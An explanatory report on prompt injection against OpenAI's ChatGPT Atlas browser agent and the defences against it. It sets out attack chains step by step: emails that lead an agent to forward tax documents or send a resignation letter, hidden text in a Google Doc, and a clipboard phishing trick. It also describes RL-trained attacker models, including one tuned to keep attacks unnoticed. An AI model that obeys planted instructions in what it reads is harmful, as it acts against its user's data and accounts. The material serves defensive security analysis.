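# OpenAI's public acknowledgment that prompt injection in ChatGPT Atlas remains unsolved

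## What ChatGPT Atlas was and how prompt injection works against it

ChatGPT Atlas was an OpenAI web browser with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, built in. It launched on 21 October 2025 and stopped working on 9 August 2026, the date OpenAI had set in a help page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI built it on Chromium, the open-source code that also underlies Google's Chrome, and new users could import their bookmarks, saved passwords and history. ChatGPT answered questions about the page on screen in a sidebar, and in agent mode it could operate the browser on the user's behalf.

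Agent mode exposed its users to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content an AI system reads, to make the system do something its user did not ask for. The instructions might be in a web page, an email or a shared document. OpenAI warned of this risk on launch day and has since published several accounts of its attempts to reduce it, but has not claimed a complete fix in any of them.

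### What agent mode could do

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced the browser for Mac users worldwide, with Windows and phone versions to follow. The browser was free, but agent mode was a preview for subscribers to the paid Plus, Pro and Business plans. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a dinner party gives the agent a recipe, and it finds a grocery store, fills a cart and orders the food. An AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user is called a browser agent.

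The agent worked in the user's own browsing session, which causes most of the security problem. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser to identify them on later visits. An agent in the same session can therefore open the person's webmail already signed in, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* lists using signed-in sites among the feature's advantages.

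OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, and reaching other applications and files on the computer. According to the launch notes, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, the agent also could not access saved passwords or autofill data. The password restriction protects less than it seems to, because an agent that is already logged in to a site doesn't need the password. Two other safeguards addressed logged-in accounts. Watch Mode was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites unless the user kept the tab in view, and logged-out mode had the agent work without the user's signed-in accounts.

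So the limits mostly kept damage inside the browser, where many people access their email, bank accounts and work documents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, an update on 24 February 2026 made the agent more persistent on tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. This helps users, but it also exposes the agent to many more strangers' messages in one session.

Users saw an on-screen warning that "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards" and then access a user's data or act in the user's name on signed-in sites. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reproduced the text.

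### Direct and indirect injection

Researchers use "prompt injection" for two different situations. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers on automated attacks, distinguishes them by where the hostile text comes from.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types a message meant to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the rules a company has given its customer-service bot. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* compares this to a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the cashier to ignore the rules and hand over the cash drawer. A language model might comply with such a request, though a human cashier would not.

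In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions somewhere the AI system will later read them, without taking part in the conversation. An innocent user then triggers the attack by asking for something ordinary. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling any AI system that screens it to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter would trigger the attack by running the screening and would see nothing odd.

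Indirect injection is the main danger for a browser agent because its tasks require reading text written by other people. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where the agent might encounter hostile instructions. An attacker only needs to get the agent to follow those instructions, and does not have to find a bug in the browser or deceive a person.

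### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which engineers have largely fixed. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A careless site would build each command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, such as a name in a search box. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead could get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The command's structure is already set, so nothing in the visitor's text can change it. This guarantee is deterministic, meaning that fixed rules enforce it every time.

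A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all go into the same sequence. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), data and instructions do not reach the model in separate channels, so attackers can send instructions through the data.

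NIST calls this flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C grants that the two look alike from outside but thinks the comparison is dangerous. Databases treat commands and values differently, so engineers had a distinction to enforce, whereas a model has "only ever 'next token'". He and NIST agree about the cause, but he worries that engineers who hear "injection" will expect an equally effective fix.

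Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each piece of text in tags that give its source (system, user, or the output of a tool such as a web browser). They also train models to rank those sources, with tool output at the bottom, to be used as information but never followed as instructions. But the tags are themselves just more input, and whether the model respects them depends on its training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore classes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

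In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give some direct evidence of how the labels fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they ran the classifiers on injected text, text written to sound like a user registered inside the model as user text, even though it was tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

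Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injection for two reasons. It may recognise the text as outside data and so ignore any command in it, or it may recognise a familiar type of attack. The difference matters for judging any defence that rests on training, because only the first ability would carry over to attacks nobody has seen yet. They argue that current defences rely mostly on the second, citing tests in which models with near-perfect benchmark scores failed almost every time against humans who kept adapting their attacks.

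*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture to help it separate instructions from data. In a standard model, each token starts out as the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for data tokens, so the two look different from the first layer of processing onward. On a benchmark of injections hidden in text, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, averaged over the models tested. On a harder benchmark, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. These results are encouraging because the models were small and had no safety training, and the gain came from the architecture alone. But the design only makes successful attacks less frequent, whereas a parameterised query reliably prevents a malicious entry from being run as a command.

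### Red teaming and attack success rate

Without a guarantee against prompt injection, developers have to rely on measuring how well their systems resist it. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. By launch, OpenAI had spent thousands of hours red teaming the agent behind Atlas. Red teaming used to produce mainly a list of weaknesses to fix, but increasingly it also produces an attack success rate, which needs more care than it tends to get.

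In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge rules successful. They show that its meaning varies between studies, and even within one, depending on what counts as success, which attacks are tested, what the attacker may know or do, and how the results are combined.

The same test results can give very different attack success rates depending on how they are counted. Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and one attempt works in each of six scenarios and none in the other four. Counted per attempt, the attack success rate is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%. Counted per scenario, where one success is enough, it is 60%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a defence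 that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once against someone who tries 100 times.

OpenAI uses both conventions. Wallace and colleagues count the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, while *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's web post on the same work, also reports an average over all attempts. The per-attempt figure is closer to the risk from one stray malicious web page, while the per-scenario figure is closer to the risk from an attacker who has picked a target and keeps trying.

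### The tax-documents case

OpenAI's December 2025 post gives a hypothetical attack on an Atlas user. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The attacker sends the user an email. This takes nothing more than the user's address. The message contains instructions meant for an AI agent, telling it to drop the user's request and forward tax documents to an address the attacker controls.
2. Some time later the user asks the agent to go through the unread mail and summarise the key points.
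3. The agent, already signed in to the mailbox, opens the messages. The attacker's text now sits in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.
4. The model chooses its next action on the basis of that whole sequence. If it follows the planted instructions, it stops summarising and looks for the tax documents.
5. The agent forwards them. To the mail provider this looks like the account's owner sending an email.

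Training can first help at step 4, by making the model more likely to treat the injected instructions as part of the mail and carry on with the summary. This is the best outcome for the user, who gets the summary and loses nothing, but it isn't guaranteed, for the reasons above.

A monitor is a separate automated system that looks for injections and blocks them, either when the hostile text comes in or when the agent starts to act on it. OpenAI runs several, according to its post *Understanding prompt injections* (7 November 2025). When OpenAI learns of a new attack, it can update a monitor faster than it can train the model to resist it, but both still have to recognise the attack.

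Before step 5, the agent could stop and ask the user for confirmation, as OpenAI designed its agents to do before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email. That should work well here, because a user who asked for a summary has no reason to approve an outgoing message full of tax documents. It works less well in a similar case from the November post, where the user asks the agent to answer the night's mail and an injection gets it to send out bank statements. That user expects outgoing messages and may approve a batch without reading closely. Another weakness is that, according to the launch notes, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to ask before many important actions. To the extent that asking is a trained behavior, it depends on the same model the attacker has just misled.

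The remaining option is to withhold access. An agent in logged-out mode cannot open the mailbox, so no wording in an email can make it forward messages from there, but it cannot summarise the mail either. Permission to read but not send would break the chain at step 5 and still allow the summary. However, an agent working through an ordinary signed-in web page can do whatever the account owner can do there, including send email.

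OpenAI's main public disclosures about the problem came on four dates:

- 22 October 2025: the day after the launch, OpenAI's security chief publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem.
- 22 December 2025: OpenAI described an automated attacker, a language model it had trained to find injections that work against Atlas, and wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.
- 11 March 2026: OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argued for designing systems so that a successful manipulation does limited harm.
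- 15 July 2026: OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a much stronger automated attacker, and published failure rates for its newest model against it.

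## The security chief's statement of October 2025

OpenAI published little on launch day about how Atlas would resist prompt injection. Near the end of the launch post, it warned that its safeguards "will not stop every attack" and referred readers to a safety document from July for details. On 22 October, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, gave a fuller account in a long post on X. When Fortune asked OpenAI for comment that week, the company pointed to Stuckey's post (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). The post can therefore be treated as the company's answer, although it came from one executive's account.

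### The figures on record

The July document, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, which did web tasks in a remote browser before OpenAI built it into Atlas. OpenAI tested the model on sets of cases containing planted instructions and measured how often it resisted them. For the visual browser, where the agent works from screenshots of the page, OpenAI also gave scores for versions of Operator, an earlier browser agent, built on two OpenAI models.

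| What the planted instructions aimed at | ChatGPT agent | Operator (4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the agent or extracting data; text browser, synthetic cases | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| The same; visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation; visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Leaking data the agent must first go and fetch; visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

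In the tax-documents attack the agent has to find the files, and the model failed a third of tests of that kind. It also did worse than the o3 version of Operator on tests of both kinds of data theft.

These results are for the model alone, without the monitors, confirmation requests or Watch Mode. The complete product should have stopped more attacks, but OpenAI didn't say how many more. The red-teaming scenarios were presumably also tougher than anything on a typical web page. But a fixed set of cases doesn't adapt the way an attacker does, and Atlas had since put the agent into sessions where the user was already signed in. Neither the launch post nor Stuckey's post contained newer numbers.

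In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked in 99.9% of such cases for high-stakes messages and in all of them for financial transactions. OpenAI ran these tests to find out whether the agent would make mistakes on its own, so they don't show how often it would still ask after falling for an injection.

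People had started attacking Atlas within hours of its release. On launch day, a researcher who posts as P1njc70r hid pale grey instructions in a Google Docs page, and ChatGPT printed the researcher's slogan instead of a summary, according to Tangermann, in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*. The technology news site The Register reproduced the trick. The next day, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator showed a website on which every button copied a phishing link to the clipboard, so an agent clicking around the site would leave the link there for its user to paste later. According to Pliny's explanation in Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025), the copying happened in the page's underlying code, where the agent never saw the text. This isn't strictly a prompt injection, since the model doesn't read any planted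 instruction. The Google Docs trick is one, though it only changed an answer.

### What Stuckey wrote

Two critics went through Stuckey's post almost line by line. Willison (2025), who had complained on launch day that OpenAI had explained too little, did so in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Michael Bargury, a security researcher who had been comparing prompt injection to malware since at least 2024, annotated both Stuckey's post and Willison's on his own site, mbgsec, under the same title.

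Stuckey began with ordinary errors, writing that the agent could buy the wrong product or forget to check with the user before an important action. Willison left this passage out of his quotations, but OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, reposted the full text. Failing to check with the user also matters for security, because confirmation requests are a defence against injection.

He then wrote that attackers using prompt injection could aim for something as modest as biasing the agent's opinion while it shopped, or as serious as getting it to fetch and leak private email or login credentials. Bargury was glad to see the shopping example, since most discussion concerns stolen data. Confirmation requests also work badly in this case, because a user who approves a purchase sees the product the agent recommended but cannot tell that a web page biased the recommendation.

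Stuckey said the long-term goal was for users to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". Willison objected that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system can't be held to account in that way. Bargury took the goal as a hope that much more capable AI would one day make the problem disappear, and objected that engineers could do a lot about it now. An agent also differs from a colleague in scale, because a con artist who fools a colleague has fooled one person, whereas a trick that works on the model inside Atlas will probably work on many other users' agents until OpenAI blocks it.

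Stuckey said the work behind the launch included extensive red teaming, new training methods that reward the model for ignoring malicious instructions, overlapping guardrails, and new systems to detect and block attacks, but he gave no results for any of it. Bargury wanted to hear more about the guardrails but expected little from the training. About 18 months earlier, OpenAI had announced its "instruction hierarchy", a way of training models to rank instructions by their source, and in his view it had made no difference to attackers. The system card only partly supports him. Scores for resisting attempts to divert the agent improved from one product to the next, but the newer agent scored worse on data theft than the o3 version of Operator.

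After the list, in the sentence that drew the most attention, Stuckey wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that adversaries would spend significant time and resources on making the agent fall for it. He did not call the problem unsolvable, but OpenAI moved closer to that position in December, when it compared prompt injection to scams. Willison welcomed the open acknowledgment, which came three years after people had started discussing the problem, and Bargury praised Stuckey for engaging with the security community.

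This admission, one day after release, raises the question of whether OpenAI should have shipped agent mode at all. Neither Willison nor Bargury called for its withdrawal in these replies, though Willison had written on launch day that the risks felt "insurmountably high" and that he wouldn't trust any browser agent until security researchers had tested it thoroughly. In OpenAI's favour, agent mode was an optional preview with a warning on screen, and other companies had released similar products on similar terms. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* pointed out that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, also relied mainly on users' watchfulness to protect its Claude for Chrome agent. But a warning only helps people who understand it, and George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that most people who download AI browsers don't understand what they are sharing.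 OpenAI could have answered much of this criticism by first releasing the agent without access to users' accounts, but the agent would then have lacked a good part of what OpenAI was advertising.

### Logged-out mode and Watch Mode

Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't need the user's accounts. In that mode, the agent didn't use the browser's existing cookies and couldn't be logged in to any account unless the user specifically approved it, according to OpenAI's help page. The protection therefore lasted only until the user approved a login, and it didn't prevent biased shopping recommendations, which don't require an account.

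Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" and said he often worked that way, having coding agents open websites in a browser without his logins. Bargury liked it too, but doubted that people would use it when logged-in mode was also available. His doubt seems reasonable, since the agent is much more useful when it can reach the user's mail, documents and shopping accounts.

For logged-in mode, Stuckey advised sticking to narrowly defined actions on very trusted sites. Adding ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer, he wrote, than a request like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed." The second request is so broad that almost any injected instruction could pass for part of the job. If the user has asked only for groceries, forwarding a document is plainly off-task, and both the model and a monitor are more likely to notice it.

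His other condition, that the site be trusted, is harder to apply. People trust Google Docs and their webmail as services, but strangers write much of what appears there, as the hidden text in the Google Docs demonstration had just shown. A grocery site may carry reviews and sellers' descriptions that the shop didn't write. A user would need to judge whether everyone who can put text on the page is trustworthy, and few people could do that for any large site.

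OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* had given the same warning about open-ended email tasks for that earlier product, and OpenAI repeated it in December. Yet OpenAI's example for the February 2026 update was going through a crowded inbox. A user could still follow the advice by asking only for a list of action items, though the agent would be reading the same messages from strangers.

Stuckey wrote that Watch Mode alerted the user that a site was sensitive and paused the agent when the user left the tab. In the July card, OpenAI had given email and banking as examples of sensitive contexts and had said the mode stayed on for the rest of the task once triggered. The Atlas launch post mentioned only "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions", and Stuckey didn't list the sites either.

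Willison tried Watch Mode the same day on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and on an online bank, the one kind of site that the launch post had named. Neither seemed to trigger it, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. One person's check of two sites is weak evidence, and the tab may have remained the active one inside Atlas while another program covered it. Even then, Watch Mode would have let him stop watching, which OpenAI had built it to prevent.

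Willison compared Watch Mode to driver-assistance systems that require hands on the wheel, and wanted to see it working before he counted it as protection. Bargury asked why the AI that triggers Watch Mode would resist an attacker who can hijack the agent. His objection is weaker if the trigger is a fixed list of web addresses, because a list involves no model to fool. The phrase "specific sensitive sites" suggests a list, though OpenAI didn't say so. Bargury wanted hard boundaries of this sort, such as a rule that the agent can't act on GitHub without a human involved. But he acknowledged that rules covering whole sites would make the agent less useful and would tire users until they approved actions without looking.

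More broadly, Willison complained that logged-in mode leaves security decisions to users, which he called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". Under Stuckey's advice, a user had to choose the mode, judge the site, narrow the request and then keep watching. Stuckey closed by comparing the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn responsible habits. Willison doubted that the average person ever learned to avoid viruses. He thought efforts to stop them had gone much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what any program can do.

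People also drop careful habits when nothing bad happens. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Willison quoted in December 2025, described organisations that stop human oversight of AI systems because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for robust security. Someone who has watched an agent fill forty grocery carts without incident is likely to stop supervising it too.

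### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Willison's most general argument was that guardrails can't be a credible answer to prompt injection, because "99% is a failing grade" in application security. If there is any way past them, however obscure, a motivated attacker will find it. He had made much the same point in June 2025, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, about vendors whose products claimed to catch 95% of attacks. He also worried that Stuckey's phrase "defense in depth", meaning several imperfect protections used together, could give users a false sense of safety.

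Willison disputes the claim that no security fix is perfect, which people often use to argue that one that works 99% of the time is still worth having. Parameterised queries protect a database completely against SQL injection when programmers apply them correctly, and correcting a mistake restores full protection. He argues that if the protection were only 99% effective, nothing people do online that involves such a database would be safe.

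The comparison doesn't prove that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is worthless. No such fix is available for a language model, so the practical choice is between partial protection and withholding access. Willison's argument is strongest when applied to access, because a 99% filter is a poor reason to give an agent free use of a mailbox.

How much a 1% failure rate matters depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure leads the defender to identify the attacker and shut them out with probability $d$. Someone who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

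$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

If $p$ is 1% and the defender detects no failures, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If the defender catches 1% of failures, the attacker's chance falls to about 50%. At 10% it is about 9%, and at 50% it is about 2%. So a 99% defence can be quite good if failed attempts are dangerous for the attacker, but it is close to useless if they aren't.

Attackers appeared to have little to lose from a failed attempt on Atlas, since sending an email costs almost nothing and the recipient may never notice. Anyone with a paid subscription could also test an attack by running the agent on their own pages and mailboxes, refining the wording until it worked, and only then sending it to a victim. Attackers who were caught could open new accounts, which would weaken the penalty. To make this harder, OpenAI would have to detect the testing, which is possible because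 it ran through OpenAI's own service.

The argument is weaker for attackers who don't choose a target and adapt. If a scammer plants one crude injection on a forum and never refines it, cutting its success rate from 50% to 1% spares most of the people it would otherwise have harmed. Willison's standard also fits irreversible harms, such as a leaked email, better than it fits payments, which a bank can sometimes reverse.

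The 99% figure was generous for October 2025. In the system card's tests, the model reached it only on synthetic text pages, and OpenAI hadn't published a score for all the layers working together. Combining layers can block more attacks. If a model fails against 33% of attacks and a separate monitor misses 3%, only about 1% get through both, provided the two fail independently. Their failures are no longer independent if an attacker searches for wording that beats both. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models still failed against between 2.94% and 3.77% of attempts in the company's indirect-injection tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

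### Seeing attacks across all users

Willison most liked the measure Stuckey called rapid response, which used systems to identify attack campaigns and block them quickly. Because all Atlas users relied on OpenAI's service, the company could look for new attack patterns across its whole user base. Willison recognised that this was bad luck for the first people an attack reached, but he expected each new technique to work only briefly. In December OpenAI said it also used what it saw to imitate outside attackers' methods in its own testing and strengthen its defences.

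Bargury disagreed sharply, writing that attackers now generate injections automatically, so they always have more that work, and that blocking one more prompt amounts to public relations. He strongly agreed with Stuckey's virus comparison but drew the opposite lesson from it. Antivirus programs that relied on lists of known malware failed, he argued, and lists of bad prompts would fail too, even when training hides the list inside a model's weights.

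Both of them have a point, but about different attackers. A campaign that sends similar text to thousands of people leaves many traces, and OpenAI is better placed than any single user to connect them. Blocking the campaign early protects most of its targets and forces the attacker to develop something new. An attack on one chosen person may leave a single trace. If OpenAI's monitors miss it, discovery depends on the victim noticing and reporting the attack, which the victim of a biased recommendation will probably never do.

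On 28 October, six days after Pliny demonstrated the clipboard trick, OpenAI noted in its Atlas release notes that agent tasks now used a clipboard separate from the user's own. The notes don't mention Pliny, and since the demonstration was public, the fix isn't evidence that OpenAI's monitoring worked. The change is closer to the engineering Bargury had asked for. A malicious button could still fill the agent's clipboard, but the user would no longer paste from it. This protection was more durable because it didn't depend on the model or a monitor recognising an attack.

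## The automated attacker described in December 2025

On 22 December 2025, two months after Stuckey's post, OpenAI announced that it had updated the Atlas agent for all users with a retrained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI had prepared the update after its automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI explained that it had trained one language model to attack the agent, then trained the agent to resist the attacks that succeeded. Fortune (2025) quoted Stuckey as saying that the company was "investing heavily in automated red teaming, reinforcement learning, and rapid response loops".

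The separate clipboard that OpenAI introduced in October had blocked one attack without touching the model. The December work concentrated on the model itself.

### How the attacker practised

The attacker's job was to write text that would make the Atlas agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction. OpenAI let it test its drafts before settling on one, which the company called "try before it ships":

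1. The attacker drafts an injection while it is still reasoning, in the text a model writes for itself before it answers.
2. It sends the draft to a separate simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had met the injection in the middle of a task.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the run, including the agent's written reasoning and every action it took.
4. The attacker reads the record, revises the draft and runs the simulation again. It can do this several times.
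5. The attacker commits to a final version. If the attack works, training makes similar attacks more likely in future.

The attacker can learn more from the record than from a pass or fail result. If the agent read a planted email but ignored it because the request had nothing to do with the user's task, the attacker can tie the request to the task in the next draft. If the agent never opened the email, the attacker should change the subject line instead of the request.

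Wallace and colleagues later measured how much revising helps an attacker model. With the same number of tries at a target, the model broke more test cases when it made them one after another, reading each result, than when it made them independently. The gap was largest when it had many tries. The attacker used direct injections and had no special training, so the gain came from the feedback alone.

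OpenAI also stressed that its attacker could read the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't show to outsiders, and called this an "asymmetric advantage". Someone testing injections on their own Atlas account could see what the agent did but would have to guess why. Attackers often know even less. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) treats even seeing the target's full output as a stronger assumption than indirect injection normally allows, since the attacker plants some text and may never learn what happened to it.

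This should help OpenAI find a given attack sooner than an outsider would. But an outsider needs only one working injection, and OpenAI's attacker may never have tried it. So the advantage helps most if both try similar attacks, which is hard to know in advance.

OpenAI wrote little about the simulator and didn't explain how it reproduced websites and mailboxes, or whether the simulated agent had the same monitors and confirmation requests as the real one. If the simulator is too easy to attack, OpenAI wastes some training on attacks that would have failed anyway. A simulator that is too hard to attack is worse, because an attack that works only in the real product would go unnoticed.

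### Why OpenAI used reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Developers need a way to recognise a successful attack, but they don't have to supply examples. OpenAI's three reasons for using this method concerned delayed success, stronger base models and the behaviour of human attackers.

OpenAI wrote that most earlier automated red teaming had found simple failures, such as getting a model to output a particular phrase or take a single unintended action. OpenAI's attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. Whether such an attack has worked becomes clear only at the end, and reinforcement learning can use that one result to adjust everything the attacker wrote.

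The difficulty is that successes against a well-defended model are rare as well as late. Public experiments show how much this matters. Chen and colleagues used a method that has the attacker make several attempts at the same goal and scores each attempt against the rest of its group. So did Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its score is

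$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the attacker makes eight attempts. If one works, it scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training pushes the attacker towards the one that worked. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the attacker learns nothing. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds against a target, more than 99% of such groups contain no success.

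Wen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the attacker. With plain training, it reached its goal in about 60% of cases against a target of the same small type, but almost never against commercial models with defences. Their solution, which they called RL-Hammer, was to train the attacker against an easy target and a hard one at the same time, with partial credit for beating only one. The attacker found its first working strategies on the easy model, and some of them also worked on the hard one.

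Chen and colleagues built an even smaller attacker, AutoInject, and solved the problem differently. A second model compares each new attempt with the best one so far and judges which is more likely to succeed, so the attacker gets more reward for a near miss than for a hopeless attempt. On banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the target, AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases. Its success rate fell to 25.0% without the comparisons and to 19.4% without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's simulator also lets its attacker learn from failures, but by giving it a record to read during the attempt.

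Wen and colleagues used two public tests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and Chen and colleagues used only AgentDojo. In InjecAgent, the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to misuse. AgentDojo is more realistic and gives the agent full sets of tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging.

| Attacker | Test | Target model | Best ready-made attack | Trained attacker |
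|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| RL-Hammer | InjecAgent | GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| RL-Hammer | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 21% | 51% |
| AutoInject | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| AutoInject | AgentDojo | GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| AutoInject | AgentDojo, hardest tasks | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.1% | 21.9% |

The percentages are shares of test cases in which the attacker reached its goal. The two attackers aren't directly comparable, because RL-Hammer faced cases it hadn't trained on, while AutoInject could practise up to 260 times on each case it was scored on. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same harmful instructions as if they came from the user, it carried them out only 63% of the time, so the attacker's 51% against that model is most of what could be expected.

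These models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. Someone who tested GPT-5 only with the ready-made prompts would have concluded that it was immune. Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, also looked nearly safe until an attacker adapted to it.

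Two features of AgentDojo limit how far the results apply to Atlas. Its tasks involve calling tools directly, not browsing web pages. It also expects the agent to act at once, and Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification first, which broke the test. They took this to suggest that training models to check with the user before sensitive actions may be an effective defence.

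OpenAI argued that its automated attacker would improve as its base models did, because it had trained its most capable models as attackers. Outside attackers can benefit from better models too, since anyone can download a capable open model and train it. OpenAI would keep its lead only if its models and computing power stayed ahead of theirs.

The remaining reason was that reinforcement learning resembles the way skilled human attackers work. They try something, see what happens and build on whatever succeeds, and more computing power allows more of this searching. The resemblance is weaker in the variety of attacks. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer tended to settle on one pattern and use it for nearly every goal. When they added a reward for variety, the attacker changed the capitalisation or put an irrelevant question in front of essentially the same injection. Separate training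 runs settled on different patterns, so running many attackers may increase variety.

A defender wants to find every kind of attack, but an attacker model that has found one reliable trick has little reason to look for another. OpenAI reported that its attacker found strategies that had appeared in neither its human red teaming nor outside reports, which suggests that it did explore. However, the company didn't say how many of these strategies there were or how much they differed from one another.

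### The resignation letter

OpenAI's demo showed one of the attacker's exploits. The attacker had written an email instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the latest unread email, according to the captions reproduced in Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*. It treated the planted instructions as authoritative, sent the resignation and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

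CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* called the scenario hypothetical. The inbox in the demo was staged, but OpenAI described the attack as a real exploit that its automated attacker had found and that the company then used to strengthen Atlas. It was therefore more than an illustration like the tax-documents case.

OpenAI's advice against broad requests wouldn't have helped the user in this example, because asking for an out-of-office reply is already a narrow request. Writing the reply didn't require reading a stranger's message, but the agent came across one because it was working in the mailbox.

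OpenAI also doesn't mention a confirmation request before the agent sent the letter. If the demo left nothing out, the injection got past the confirmation step as well, presumably because the same misled model controlled whether the request appeared.

This attack is also fairly conspicuous, because the user gets no out-of-office reply and the chief executive will probably get in touch. AutoInject shows that attacks can be made less noticeable. It rewarded its attacker for letting the user's own task succeed alongside the attack, and GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 80.4% without one. A user who got the expected result would have no reason to look further. To train this way, the attacker must know whether the user's task succeeded, which is difficult for an outsider but easy for a company running its own simulator.

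After the update, the agent noticed the planted email and asked the user how to proceed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. The user learns of the attack and stays in control, but must answer before the agent writes the reply. OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether the retrained model or one of the monitors around it caught the email.

The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of a general improvement, because OpenAI had used this same exploit to strengthen the agent. A more useful demonstration would have used an attack that OpenAI had kept out of training, or at least a reworded version of this one.

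### The rapid response loop

OpenAI called its process a rapid response loop. When the attacker finds a new class of successful injection, the company trains the agent against it, improves the safeguards around the model, releases the changes and starts searching again.

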